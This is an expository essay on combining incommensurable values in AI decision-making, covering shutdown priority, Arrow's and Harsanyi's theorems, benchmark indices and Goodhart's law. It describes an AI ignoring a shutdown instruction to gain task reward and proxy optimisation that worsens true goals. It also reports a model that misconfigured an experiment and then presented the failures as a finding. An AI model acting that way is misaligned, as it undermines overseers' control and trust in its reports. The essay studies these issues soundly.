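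The proof does not apply if the council measures safety only to the nearest hundredth. The council can then use 101 × safety + speed, because the smallest gain in safety adds 1.01 and speed can add at most 1. But a finer measure of safety or a wider range of speeds would need a larger weight on safety.

### Obedience before everything else

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, show why a large weight can fail for an AI that must always obey an instruction to shut down. Suppose the AI gets a bonus of 11 for obeying and at most 10 for finishing a task. The bonus is large enough if there is only one task, but if the AI could finish three tasks by ignoring the instruction, it would gain up to 30. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 10, so the AI couldn't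 tell a good job from a bad one.

Their solution is to give each plan two scores, the first for obedience and the second for the task, and to compare task scores only when obedience scores are equal. A plan scored [1, 3] then beats one scored [0, 30] but loses to one scored [1, 10].

We can also write each list as a single number if we allow numbers that are greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Let ε be one of these. Then 1 + 3ε is greater than 0 + 30ε. Mathematicians call such number systems non-Archimedean, because no matter how many times we add ε to itself, we never reach 1. Rizza describes a large family of simple utility functions of this kind for the dictionary ordering of pairs. So someone who believes that every goal is one number can accept Debreu's proof, but has to allow numbers that are not ordinary.

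Absolute priority is most useful when options often tie on the top value. In this model an AI either obeys a shutdown instruction or it doesn't, so many plans tie and it can choose the one that does the task best. The risk of killing someone varies continuously, so hardly any two plans tie on it. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a robot with an absolute rule against killing might refuse even to drive to fetch a coffee. Shutdown could have the same problem if the AI began to consider small differences in the chance that its off switch would work. A council could avoid this problem by deciding what level of risk is safe enough, but the council would then be accepting some risk in exchange for other things.

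Benavoli and colleagues also argue that an AI should allow for incomplete preferences when it learns what people want. Developers often train chatbots on people's choices between two answers, usually without giving people the option to say they can't compare them. Suppose a user cares about helpfulness and safety. Answer A scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety, while answer B scores 0.5 and 0.7. With equal weights, both average 0.6. If she weights helpfulness slightly more on Monday and safety slightly more on Tuesday, she picks A and then B. An AI that assumes she has one utility function will treat the change as an error.

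An AI that considers its user unreliable has less reason to consult her. In one model, a robot can act, do nothing or let a person decide. If the robot thinks she makes errors but is certain of its own estimate of what she wants, it never lets her decide. But if she is rational and can report that two options are incomparable, neither acting alone nor doing nothing is ever clearly better than letting her decide. The result assumes that the robot already aims to satisfy her preferences, which developers cannot take for granted.

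### What a weighted sum loses

Instead of combining its objectives in advance, an AI can keep them as a vector. Suppose a council has three plans, and gives each a score for hospitals followed by a score for courts:

- hospitals only: (1, 0)
- courts only: (0, 1)
- balanced: (0.4, 0.4)

The balanced plan never has the highest weighted sum, even though neither of the other plans is better for both services. If hospitals have a weight of w and courts a weight of 1 − w, the hospitals-only plan scores w, the courts-only plan scores 1 − w, and the balanced plan always scores 0.4. Since w and 1 − w add up to 1, at least one of them is 0.5 or more. An AI that maximised any such sum would therefore leave the city without courts or without hospitals.

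Values with no common scale are a problem for Silver and Sutton's claim that one reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that the best compromise may be one that no set of weights would select. They also consider vector rewards more general, since a single reward is a vector with one entry.

They also cite animals, which have separate drives such as hunger, thirst and pain. Pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours, so they argue that one signal could not combine the two. This evidence is weaker because a hungry animal in pain still has to do one thing at a time, and its choices might follow a single ranking even if its body uses many signals.

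Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, point out that in a weighted sum, a high score on one value can hide a serious failure on another. With equal weights, a chatbot's answer that scores 10 for helpfulness and −4 for safety totals 6, so it ranks above an answer that scores 3 for helpfulness and 2 for safety, which totals 5.

Maximising a single number can still lead us to the balanced plan if that number isn't a weighted sum. For example, we could score each plan by whichever of its two services scores lower, which gives the balanced plan 0.4 and the other two 0. The three plans are therefore a good argument against weighted sums, but not against maximising one number.

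In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley accept that such formulas can work but describe several drawbacks. An AI that receives only the final score may have to wait until the end of a task for any feedback, because a service that is doing well may later fall behind. This delay slows its learning. The AI also needs to track how each service has done so far, so it might as well learn from the separate scores.

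Chance creates a further difficulty. Suppose the council tosses a coin to choose between the hospitals-only and courts-only plans. Each service gets 0.5 on average, more than the 0.4 it would get from the balanced plan. But one service always gets nothing, so the average score of the worse service is 0. The coin is the better choice if the council tosses it every day and cares only about each service's total for the year, but the balanced plan is better if one toss decides the whole year. An AI that receives only the final score for the worse service can pursue only the aim that favours the balanced plan.

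The design that Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley prefer gives the AI separate rewards, but the AI still uses a function to combine them into one number before it acts. They report that Sutton once told them "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". Their disagreement with him is partly about when to combine the objectives, rather than whether to combine them.

### Whether an optimiser can recognise a hard choice

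Wang argues that an AI built to optimise cannot tell when options are incomparable. Suppose it has to book a holiday in either Lisbon, which is cheaper, or Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture. If it combines price and architecture into a weighted sum, it will always find a winner or a tie. If it scores them separately, it will find that neither city is better on both counts and list them both. But it would also list both options when the choice is easy, such as between eating a cake and preventing the Holocaust, because the cake tastes better.

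As a remedy, Wang suggests giving the AI several sets of weights and having it treat a choice as hard when different sets favour different options. Suppose Lisbon scores 8 for cost and 5 for architecture, and Barcelona scores 5 and 8. If cost counts for 45%, Barcelona wins by 6.65 to 6.35. If cost counts for 55%, Lisbon wins by the same margin. If a slightly cheaper flight raises Lisbon's cost score to 8.1, Barcelona still wins at 45%, so the choice remains hard, just as £500 did not settle the choice of career. Raising the score to 9 makes Lisbon the winner with either weight.

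Wang has not tested this idea. If it works, engineers could build an AI that recognises hard choices using only ordinary optimisers, so the current inability to recognise them would be a result of how optimisers are now built rather than a limit on what could be built. Someone would still have to set the range of weights. An AI that considered every weight from 30% to 70% would classify many more choices as hard than one that considered only those from 45% to 55%.

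Wang thinks that a chatbot that recommends Lisbon is playing the part of an adviser by predicting text, rather than making a choice. This view is less convincing when the chatbot also books the flight. Bao and colleagues gave four language models 91 prompts that involved conflicting aims, disagreement between people or missing information. Only 13.7% of the 364 responses fully recognised the difficulty and dealt with it appropriately, for instance by asking for the missing information. The researchers wrote the prompts to expose such failures, so the figure doesn't measure how often models fail in ordinary use.

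An AI that recognised a hard choice could ask a person, pick at random, or change its own priorities until one option ranked higher. Wang thinks people often change their priorities in this way when they deliberate. If Sartre's student decides to fight, he makes himself into someone who puts his country first. But a self-driving car has no time to ask its passengers, and an AI that could change its own priorities might adopt priorities that people don't share.

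### Choosing without a common scale

A common reply to all these arguments is that people still have to act. The council must pass some budget, and whatever it chooses seems to imply a trade-off. Spizzirri makes a similar point against engineers who keep a vector of objectives, arguing that when the AI acts, it has to use hidden weights, pick arbitrarily or ask someone.

But a single choice reveals very little about a trade-off. If the would-be lawyer chooses music and gives up £20,000 a year, that doesn't show that music is worth at least that much to her, because she might just as reasonably have chosen law.

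The reply is stronger for repeated choices. The self-driving taxi without a fixed exchange rate took extra risk without saving any more time. If an AI makes thousands of such decisions, arbitrary picks can add up to a result that is worse in every respect. It could avoid this by choosing one set of weights from the acceptable range and keeping to it. Those weights would be a policy people had adopted, and other weights might have been just as good.

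The economist Amartya Sen offers a standard of choice that needs no common scale. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguishes choosing the best option from "maximisation", which means choosing an option that is not worse than any other and involves no largest number. By this standard, either career is a justified choice. Raz agrees, since there are good reasons for each. Chang thinks a choice is justified only if some positive relation holds between the options, and parity would be enough. Other critics worry that a trader could exploit an agent whose preferences have gaps.

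Spizzirri says that an AI that breaks ties arbitrarily gives up its claim to follow human values. If Sen is right, this is too harsh, because an AI that picks one of two incomparable options has not acted against anyone's values. But people may still care how it picks. Wang describes a study of donor livers in the United States, in which researchers simulated hundreds of rules for sharing them out. Sending livers over longer distances helps the sickest patients wherever they live, but the organs spend more time in transit. The researchers identified the rules that were worse than some alternative on every count, and left policymakers to choose among the rest. A computer could have picked one of the remaining rules at random without violating Sen's standard, but patients who would have received a liver under another rule might reasonably want a better explanation.

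## Whether scores from different domains and people can be combined

People who think all values share a scale still have to combine figures in different units, such as operations, exam marks and closed cases. They can get the arithmetic wrong even if they agree about values.

### Units and averages

Suppose computer system A takes 1 second on a short task and 1,000 seconds on a long one, while system B takes 10 and 100 seconds. If an engineer divides each of B's times by A's time for the same task, the results are 10 and 0.1, which average 5.05, so B looks about five times slower. But dividing A's times by B's gives 0.1 and 10, which also average 5.05, so A looks about five times slower.

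The divisor implicitly weights the tasks. When the engineer divides by A's times, a second on the short task counts 1,000 times as much as a second on the long one, compared with only 10 times as much when dividing by B's times.

The geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product, avoids this reversal. B's times relative to A's give √(10 × 0.1) = 1, and A's relative to B's also give 1, so the systems tie. Changing the divisor multiplies every system's geometric mean by the same factor, so their order stays the same. For the same reason, a council that scored budgets by multiplying operations by closed cases would get the same ranking whether it counted cases individually or in hundreds.

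But the geometric mean assumes that halving the time for one task makes up for doubling it for the other, however long the tasks are. Someone who has to run each task once would wait 1,001 seconds with A and 110 with B, so they would hardly consider the two equal. For the council, the same assumption makes 1% more operations worth as much as 1% more closed cases. The council could give operations more influence by squaring their number before multiplying, but it would have to choose that weighting itself.

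The geometric mean also needs scales with a true zero. Suppose one budget leads to 100 operations and an average exam mark of 60, and another leads to 120 operations and an average mark of 50. Both products are 6,000, so the budgets rank equally. If examiners subtract 30 from every mark, the products become 3,000 and 2,400, and the first budget ranks higher.

### Arrow's theorem

The council could avoid units altogether by using only rankings. Suppose it has three possible budgets:

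- X gives hospitals 50% of the money, courts 30% and schools 20%.
- Y gives schools 50%, hospitals 30% and courts 20%.
- Z gives courts 50%, schools 30% and hospitals 20%.

If three budgets, X, Y and Z, divide money among hospitals, schools and courts, and each service does better with more money, there may be no budget that is best for a majority of services. This happens when hospitals get the most money under X, then Y, then Z, while schools get the most under Y, then Z, then X, and courts get the most under Z, then X, then Y. Two of the three services then do better under X than Y, two do better under Y than Z, and two do better under Z than X. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles among voters in 1785.

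In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. His theorem concerns any rule that turns several rankings of three or more options into one. The rankings can come from voters, but nothing in the proof depends on that, so they can equally come from hospitals, schools and courts. No rule can meet all of these conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
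- Social ordering: the result is a complete and transitive ranking.
- Weak Pareto: if X is better than Y for every service, the result puts X above Y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: whether the result puts X above Y depends only on how X compares with Y for each service.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single service whose ranking always prevails, whatever is best for the others.

The proof is short when there are only two services, hospitals and courts. Suppose plan X is better than plan Y for hospitals, Y is better than X for courts, and the rule ranks X above Y. A third plan, Z, is worse than Y for both services but better than X for courts. The rule must rank Y above Z because Y is better for both services, so it must also rank X above Z. X is better than Z only for hospitals, so the rule follows the hospital ranking in this conflict too. Repeating the step with the plans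 in other positions shows that it does so in every conflict. If the rule had ranked Y above X, it would follow the court ranking in every conflict. Similar steps show that a tie between X and Y leads to a contradiction.

A council that puts safety absolutely first would accept the result, because it lets that single domain determine the ranking and uses the others only to break ties. But a council that wants to balance its services has to give up one of the other conditions.

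*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) applies the theorem to tests of language models, with measures of performance in place of voters. On a set of formal logic questions, GPT-4 was the most accurate of three older models, followed by Qwen1.5 and then GPT-3.5. Qwen1.5 was the fastest, followed by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 gave the shortest answers, followed by GPT-4 and Qwen1.5. GPT-4 therefore beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. The researchers found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects in the test. They searched many sets of three measures, which makes cycles easy to find, so a typical set may not produce one.

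Averaging each option's place in the rankings always avoids cycles, but it breaks the independence condition. Suppose X ranks first for hospitals and second for schools, and Y ranks second for hospitals and first for schools, so they tie with an average place of 1.5. If someone then proposes W, which ranks between X and Y for hospitals and last for schools, Y's average place becomes 2 and X wins. W is worse than X for both services, so the council would never choose it, but an official who wanted X could make it win by proposing W.

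Gordienko and colleagues found a real example in questions on world history. Claude-3-Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 until the researchers added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already in the ranking. Llama-2 was faster than Claude-3-Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so of the two, only Claude-3-Opus dropped a place for speed, and they swapped positions overall. Additions like this changed the order of existing models in 44 of the 57 subjects.

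### Restricting the rankings or enriching the scales

Cycles cannot arise if the options can be arranged on a line so that each service does worse the further the choice moves from its best option in either direction. Such rankings are called single-peaked, and with an odd number of services, majority voting then always produces a transitive ranking. Suppose a city is deciding whether few, some or many of its staff should work at night. Schools do best with few and worst with many, hospitals the reverse, and courts do best with some. Majority voting ranks "some" first, because it is better than "few" for courts and hospitals, and better than "many" for courts and schools.

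Gordienko and colleagues tested whether real rankings of language models are single-peaked. In 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and measures, about 41%, the rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects. They also prove that majority voting works under two other restrictions, group separability and one based on distances. Under group separability, any set of models can be split into two groups so that every measure ranks one whole group above the other. They argue that Arrow's universal domain is too demanding for tests of AI, because the measures are related in regular ways. For example, larger models tend to be more accurate but slower.

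This answer works for some sets of options, but not for the council's budgets. When preferences are single-peaked, the middle option of any three is never anyone's worst. But X, Y and Z each come last for one service, so none of them can be the middle option. The council has to divide a fixed sum among three services every year, which easily produces such conflicts.

The other way out is to use more information than rankings contain. Suppose the services' results under the three budgets are as follows:

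| | Hospitals | Schools | Courts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 3 | 5 | 18 |
| Y | 8 | 5 | 4 | 17 |
| Z | 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The totals put X first and contain no cycle. But if the unit of the school scores is arbitrary, the council could just as well multiply them all by 10. The totals would then be 45, 62 and 46, and Y would come first.

Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's conclusion still holds if every ranking also measures the gaps between options on an interval scale, as long as each scale has its own unit and zero. If the scales share a unit, a rule can add up gains and losses across services, and economists most often use money as that unit. If we can compare levels, for example by saying that courts are doing worse than schools, a rule can favour the worst-off service. If each scale has a true zero, a rule can multiply results even though the units differ. The theorem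 therefore doesn't prevent an AI from ranking a city's budgets, but the AI needs information that the separate rankings don't contain.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up people's utilities. He assumed that every individual's preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, and that those of whoever decides for the group do too. In the city's case, that is the council. He also assumed that the council is indifferent between two options whenever every resident is, and prefers one whenever every resident does. He proved that the council's utility must then be a weighted sum:

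council's utility = (a × Ana's utility) + (b × Ben's utility) + … + a constant

To see why, suppose Ana and Ben can each win (a utility of 1) or lose (a utility of 0). In one coin toss, they both win on heads and both lose on tails. In another, only Ana wins on heads and only Ben wins on tails. Each has a 50% chance of winning in either toss, so both are indifferent between the tosses, and the council must be too. Its utilities for "both win" and "both lose" must therefore add up to the same amount as its utilities for "only Ana wins" and "only Ben wins". A win for Ana then adds the same amount to the council's utility whether Ben wins or loses, as it would if the council's utility were a sum of theirs.

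A council that dislikes inequality might prefer the first toss, because Ana and Ben always end up equal. Harsanyi's defenders can ask whom this preference serves, since neither Ana nor Ben shares it. But after the second toss, one of them has won and the other has lost, and the loser may think the council should have cared about that. The economist Peter Diamond raised a related objection in 1967. If the council has one dose of medicine, most people would think it fairer to toss a coin than to hand the dose to Ana, but a sum that counts Ana and Ben equally gives the council no reason to toss the coin.

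The theorem doesn't determine the weights. A council that counted Ana's utility a thousand times as much as Ben's would meet every condition. Even "equal weights" means nothing until we match the units, because each person's utility is on an interval scale. If we double all of Ana's numbers and halve her weight, the council makes the same choices.

Economists have suggested several ways to match the units. Gonczarowski and Segev's measure does this by treating everyone as having the same amount at stake. Harsanyi suggested imagining that we have an equal chance of being anyone in the city, with that person's circumstances and tastes. But we would then have to judge whether it is better to be Ana with her bread or Ben with his coats, which is the comparison we were trying to make.

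An AI could use data on people's health, spending and daily habits, which would give it far more evidence than an economist has from a survey. It would still need a rule that connects this evidence to welfare. For example, two people who both rate their lives at 7 out of 10 are equally well off only if they use the scale in the same way.

Sen also objected that von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities, which partly reflect attitudes to risk, may not measure welfare at all. Adding them up gives some people's interests more weight because of how they feel about gambling.

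Harsanyi's theorem applies to services as well as residents if someone can give each service a utility function. But it requires everyone to use the same probabilities. Suppose a new computer system will raise the utility of either the hospitals or the courts by 10 units and lower the other's by 20, and nobody knows which will gain. Hospital managers are 90% sure that it will be the hospitals, and judges are 90% sure that it will be the courts. Each group expects its own service to gain 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 units, so both want to buy the system. But total utility is certain to fall by 10 units, so a council that adds up utilities with equal weights must refuse the purchase, even though both groups are in favour.

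### Decisions that affect who exists

Harsanyi's sum covers a fixed group of people, but some decisions affect how many people there will be, such as how a health service divides money between fertility treatment and care for older people. Population ethics is the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist.

The two obvious objectives, maximising total welfare and maximising average welfare, both have consequences that most people reject. Maximising the total leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. 200 million people whose lives are barely worth living, with a welfare of 1 each, count as better than a million people with a welfare of 100 each, because their total is 200 million rather than 100 million. Maximising the average avoids this, but it can favour adding a tortured person over adding many people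 with good lives. If a million people have a welfare of 100 each, adding another million with a welfare of 90 lowers the average to 95, while adding one tortured person with a welfare of −1,000 lowers it only to about 99.999.

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that the problem isn't limited to these two objectives. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, uses his results to argue that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a single objective function. In the simplest of these results, four plausible principles lead to a contradiction:

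1. Some equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare. Let this be a million people at 100.
2. Raising everyone in it to 101, and adding other people whose lives are worth living at 1, doesn't make things worse.
3. If the added group is large enough, it would be at least as good for everyone to have 2 instead, because that removes the inequality.
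4. It would be better still for everyone to have 3.

Steps 2 to 4 imply that the huge population at 3 is better than the million people at 100. But 3 is very low, so step 1 implies that the million people at 100 are at least as good as the huge population. Any complete and transitive ranking must therefore violate at least one of the four principles.

Learning the objective from people doesn't help if the result is still one complete ranking. Eckersley doesn't think a fixed exchange rate between total and average welfare would work either. A rate that seems sensible today could make average welfare almost irrelevant if new technology allowed a much larger population. Some philosophers accept the repugnant conclusion, but he considers it irresponsible to build it into an AI while people disagree so much.

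Eckersley prefers an AI whose ranking has gaps, so that it treats some pairs of outcomes as incomparable. He proves that if one comparison in a cycle of outcomes is uncertain, at least one other must be too. If B is at least as good as A, C at least as good as B, and D at least as good as C, then D must be at least as good as A, so A and D can't be the only incomparable pair. He admits that there is no ideal way for an AI to act when it reaches a gap.

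His argument allows an AI to have a single objective that violates a principle, but it gives a reason to expect any such objective to recommend something most people would reject, at least in decisions that change the size of the population. When the number of people is fixed, total and average welfare always give the same ranking, and this contradiction can't arise. Most of the council's choices about courts and hospital queues are probably close enough to that case. Eckersley suspects that objectives such as freedom, knowledge and fairness would produce similar contradictions if anyone studied them as closely as welfare.

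He also thinks that Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI systems, because he attributes the theorem's result to the difficulty of comparing people's preferences and the need to keep voters honest. However, none of Arrow's conditions concerns honesty. An AI might well have more information than a ballot paper contains, but it would still need common units or levels to compare different people's preferences.

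### One scale for AI systems

The most developed current attempt to put many domains on one scale concerns AI systems themselves. Researchers test them on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks in fields such as mathematics, programming and science. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results into one number for each model. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, it uses a method from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams:

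expected score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI) and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope α determines how quickly the expected score rises as capability increases. A statistical program estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the models' benchmark scores.

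A one-point rise in ECI doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in performance, let alone a fixed amount of useful work. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

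Epoch AI sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them. The zero is arbitrary, as on any interval scale, but differences have a meaning within the formula. Each extra point multiplies the ratio of a model's expected score to its shortfall from 100% by about 1.08 on WeirdML and 1.23 on ARC-AGI, wherever the model starts. The multiplier is constant because of the choice of σ, and a differently shaped curve could give different spacing between models from the same test results.

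The formula also implies that a model with a higher ECI should do better on every benchmark, because all the slopes are positive. In Arrow's terms, the index assumes that the models rank in the same order in every domain, apart from noise. This is a much stronger restriction than single-peakedness, but it may be roughly true. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) cites a study of 591 models and 12 tests in which models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, so a single factor explained much of the variation.

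A preliminary analysis in the same paper suggests that this pattern is not a permanent feature of AI. Across four benchmarks, one dimension accounted for 92% of the variation between models in 2023 and 2024, but only 64% once models that reason at length before answering had arrived. Four benchmarks are too few to establish that there is a second dimension.

The ranking of recent models also varies by domain. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the overall index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On a version limited to software engineering, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. Someone choosing a model to write software should therefore use the software engineering ranking instead of the overall one.

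A model's score can also change without any change to the model. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable 5.1 at 166 rather than 164, probably because Epoch AI recalculates the index as new results come in.

Any composite score also depends on which domains its makers include. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) introduce a benchmark with 206 tasks in 11 domains, including chip design, finance, law and trading. They leave out government and real estate to measure the fields where the most advanced AI is most valuable, and they criticise other benchmarks for choosing domains by their share of the economy. GPT-6.2 Astra comes first on their benchmark despite being weak at software engineering. Their choice of domains is reasonable for an investor, but a city council would want government to be one of the main domains.

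### Sharing a scale and offsetting failures

Using a composite score conflates two questions that Reynolds separates. The first, commensurability, is whether a difference in one score means the same as an equal difference in another. The second, compensability, is whether a gain in one score may make up for a failure in the other.

Converting all scores to a range from 0 to 1 doesn't make them comparable. A rise of 0.05 in a law score may be a quite different amount of improvement from the same rise in a mathematics score. Equal weights don't give the scores equal influence either. If a city's possible budgets have hospital scores from 0.5 to 0.9 but court scores only from 0.70 to 0.72, the budget that is best for hospitals will nearly always have the highest equally weighted average.

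A good score in one domain may not make up for a bad score in another, even when both use the same scale. Reynolds imagines a law firm that uses AI to draft memos on two subjects, with lawyers checking every draft. After the checks, 1 of 200 memos on termination clauses and 18 of 200 on notice periods still have serious defects. The firm's limit is 3%. If nine in ten requests concerned termination clauses, the overall rate would be about 1.35%, well within the limit, even though 9% of the memos on notice periods would be defective. Both rates count defects per memo, but a client with a bad memo on notice periods gains nothing from other clients' good ones.

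Reynolds also has the firm fail any memo with a citation that doesn't lead to a source, however good the rest of the memo is. A weighted sum can't express such a rule, but the firm can apply it separately and use the sum only for memos that pass. Conversely, a council may be willing to accept longer court delays in exchange for shorter hospital queues without having a common unit for the two.

Averages can hide failures even within one test. Reynolds cites 32 comparisons in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. The overall score changed by a median of less than one percentage point, but scores on individual questions typically moved by nearly seven points, some up and some down. A council that saw only the overall score would conclude that the added text made almost no difference, even though the AI had become worse at some questions.

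### The top models on real work

In October 2026, Epoch AI also tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Each model's score was the percentage of items it satisfied on the checklist that a human employee's work would have to meet (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The two leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

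Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every result if an employee had submitted it, so a score of 65% does not mean that 65% of the work was usable. The models may also have earned their points on the easier items. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Good formatting would still earn a report points, but it would not make up for this mistake.

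A later round tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard for employees, not even the two at the top of the capabilities index.

A model can therefore lead the index and still be unable to do a particular organisation's work without help. In the October round, Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on tasks that called for judgment, such as designing an uncluttered chart. Benchmarks often use tasks that are easy to grade, so a model could score very well on them but lack judgment.

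An organisation choosing between models can avoid the problem by testing them on its own work. Reynolds calls this replacement, because the local test takes the place of the general score instead of confirming it. A council could give each model a sample of last year's court files and have clerks grade the results. It would learn which model to use in its courts, but would need another test for its hospitals.

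## Whether a measured proxy survives strong optimisation

Suppose the council has settled its weights and wants its courts to reach fair verdicts without long delays. It still cannot measure fairness, so it gives its AI a proxy, such as the number of closed cases. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart warned that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it", an idea now known as Goodhart's law. How well a proxy holds up under optimisation depends on why it differs from the goal.

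### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways a proxy can fail when it is optimised. In the mildest, which they call regressional, choosing the highest score also selects for luck. Exam results, for example, reflect both pupils' knowledge and chance. If chance varies as much between schools as knowledge does, a school that scores 10 marks above average is typically only about 5 marks better. Every imperfect measure has this problem, but a council that copies the top school still does better on average than one that copies a school at random.

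Extremal failures occur when optimisation pushes a proxy outside the range in which people observed it tracking the goal. Among patients who stay in hospital for three to six days, those who leave sooner may have recovered faster. An AI that cuts the average stay to a few hours will send home people who can't yet walk.

In causal failures, changing the proxy does not affect the goal. Pupils who borrow many library books tend to read well, because keen readers borrow more. If an AI automatically issues ten books to every child, the number of loans will rise but the children will not read any better.

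Adversarial failures require someone whose aims differ from those of whoever set the measure. If the council pays its courts for each closed case, clerks can register one dispute as three cases. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, which may not be true, that British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

These failures need different remedies. More years of exam results reduce the effect of luck, and a trial in a few schools would show that issuing books doesn't improve reading, but neither would stop the clerks. Several of these failures can also occur at once, so fixing one may not be enough.

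### When the goal ends up worse than before

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. In the worst cases, optimising a proxy efficiently leaves people worse off than not optimising at all.

Overfitting is a familiar example from machine learning. Suppose a hospital admits 100, 103, 99, 102, 98 and 101 patients on six successive days, and an AI has to predict the seventh. The goal is a good prediction, and the proxy is how closely a curve fits the past. A flat line at the average, 100.5, is slightly off every day. The simplest polynomial curve through all six points fits perfectly but predicts 209 admissions for the seventh day.

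The analogy has limits. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that very large neural networks often predict best when they fit their training data perfectly. As the fit improves, the error on new data can fall, rise and then fall again, a pattern called double descent. So harder optimisation doesn't always end badly, even in machine learning. Past and future admissions are also the same kind of quantity, so more data brings the proxy closer to the goal, but the council can't learn whether verdicts were fair by counting more closed cases. Engineers can also hold back some data and stop training when the error on it starts to rise. To do something similar, the council would have to pay for an independent check, such as having retired judges reread a sample of files.

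Optimising a proxy that looks sensible can still do harm. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, studied simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control, as well as the training of a language model. In each, they started from a reasonable existing policy under which the proxy and the true goal rose and fell together. In the traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers, and higher average speeds normally go with shorter commutes. When an AI optimised average speed, total commuting time ended up longer than under the starting policy. Optimising the other three proxies also produced worse results on the true goal than the starting policy did.

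### When the slack runs out

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied how common such declines are. They built small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross, each with a true reward and a series of proxies that differed from it by increasing amounts. They then optimised each proxy more and more strongly. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and later fell. They generated the rewards at random, so the figure doesn't show how often real targets fail, but it is evidence against the idea that a decline is inevitable.

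Their explanation is geometric, and a small court can illustrate it. The judges have 10 hours a day, and in one hour they can close either three simple cases or one hard case. Suppose an hour on simple cases is really worth 1 and an hour on hard cases is worth 2. Then

closed cases = (3 × simple hours) + hard hours

true value = simple hours + (2 × hard hours)

| | Simple hours | Hard hours | Closed cases | True value |
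|---|---|---|---|---|
| At present | 1 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| No idle time left | 4 | 6 | 18 | 16 |
| Most closed cases | 10 | 0 | 30 | 10 |

At present the judges are idle for four hours. An AI that raises the count step by step fills three of those hours with simple cases and one with hard cases, because an hour of simple cases adds three times as much to the count. This raises both the number of closed cases and their total value. Once the idle time is gone, the AI can close more cases only by moving hours from hard cases to simple ones. Each hour it moves adds two closed cases and loses one unit of value. It finishes with 30 closed cases and a total value of 10, which is less value than the court had before.

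The same thing can happen with any number of actions. Karwowski and colleagues treat a policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The possible policies form a solid with flat sides, and each reward is a direction. If the proxy's direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, following the proxy from the middle of the solid increases both rewards. When the path reaches a side, it has to turn and run along that side, and the new direction may reduce the true reward. Further optimisation brings more turns, and the true reward can start falling at any of them.

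This leads to a rule for when to stop. Let θ be the largest angle that people think possible between the proxy and the true reward. The AI should stop when

(rise in proxy ÷ distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's direction)

In the court, the proxy's direction is (3, 1), which has a length of √10, or 3.16. The angle is 45 degrees, so the threshold is 2.24. While the AI fills idle time, closed cases rise by 3.16 per unit of distance. Moving an hour from hard to simple cases adds two cases over a distance of √2, a rate of 1.41. This is below the threshold, so the AI should stop when the idle time runs out, at a value of 16.

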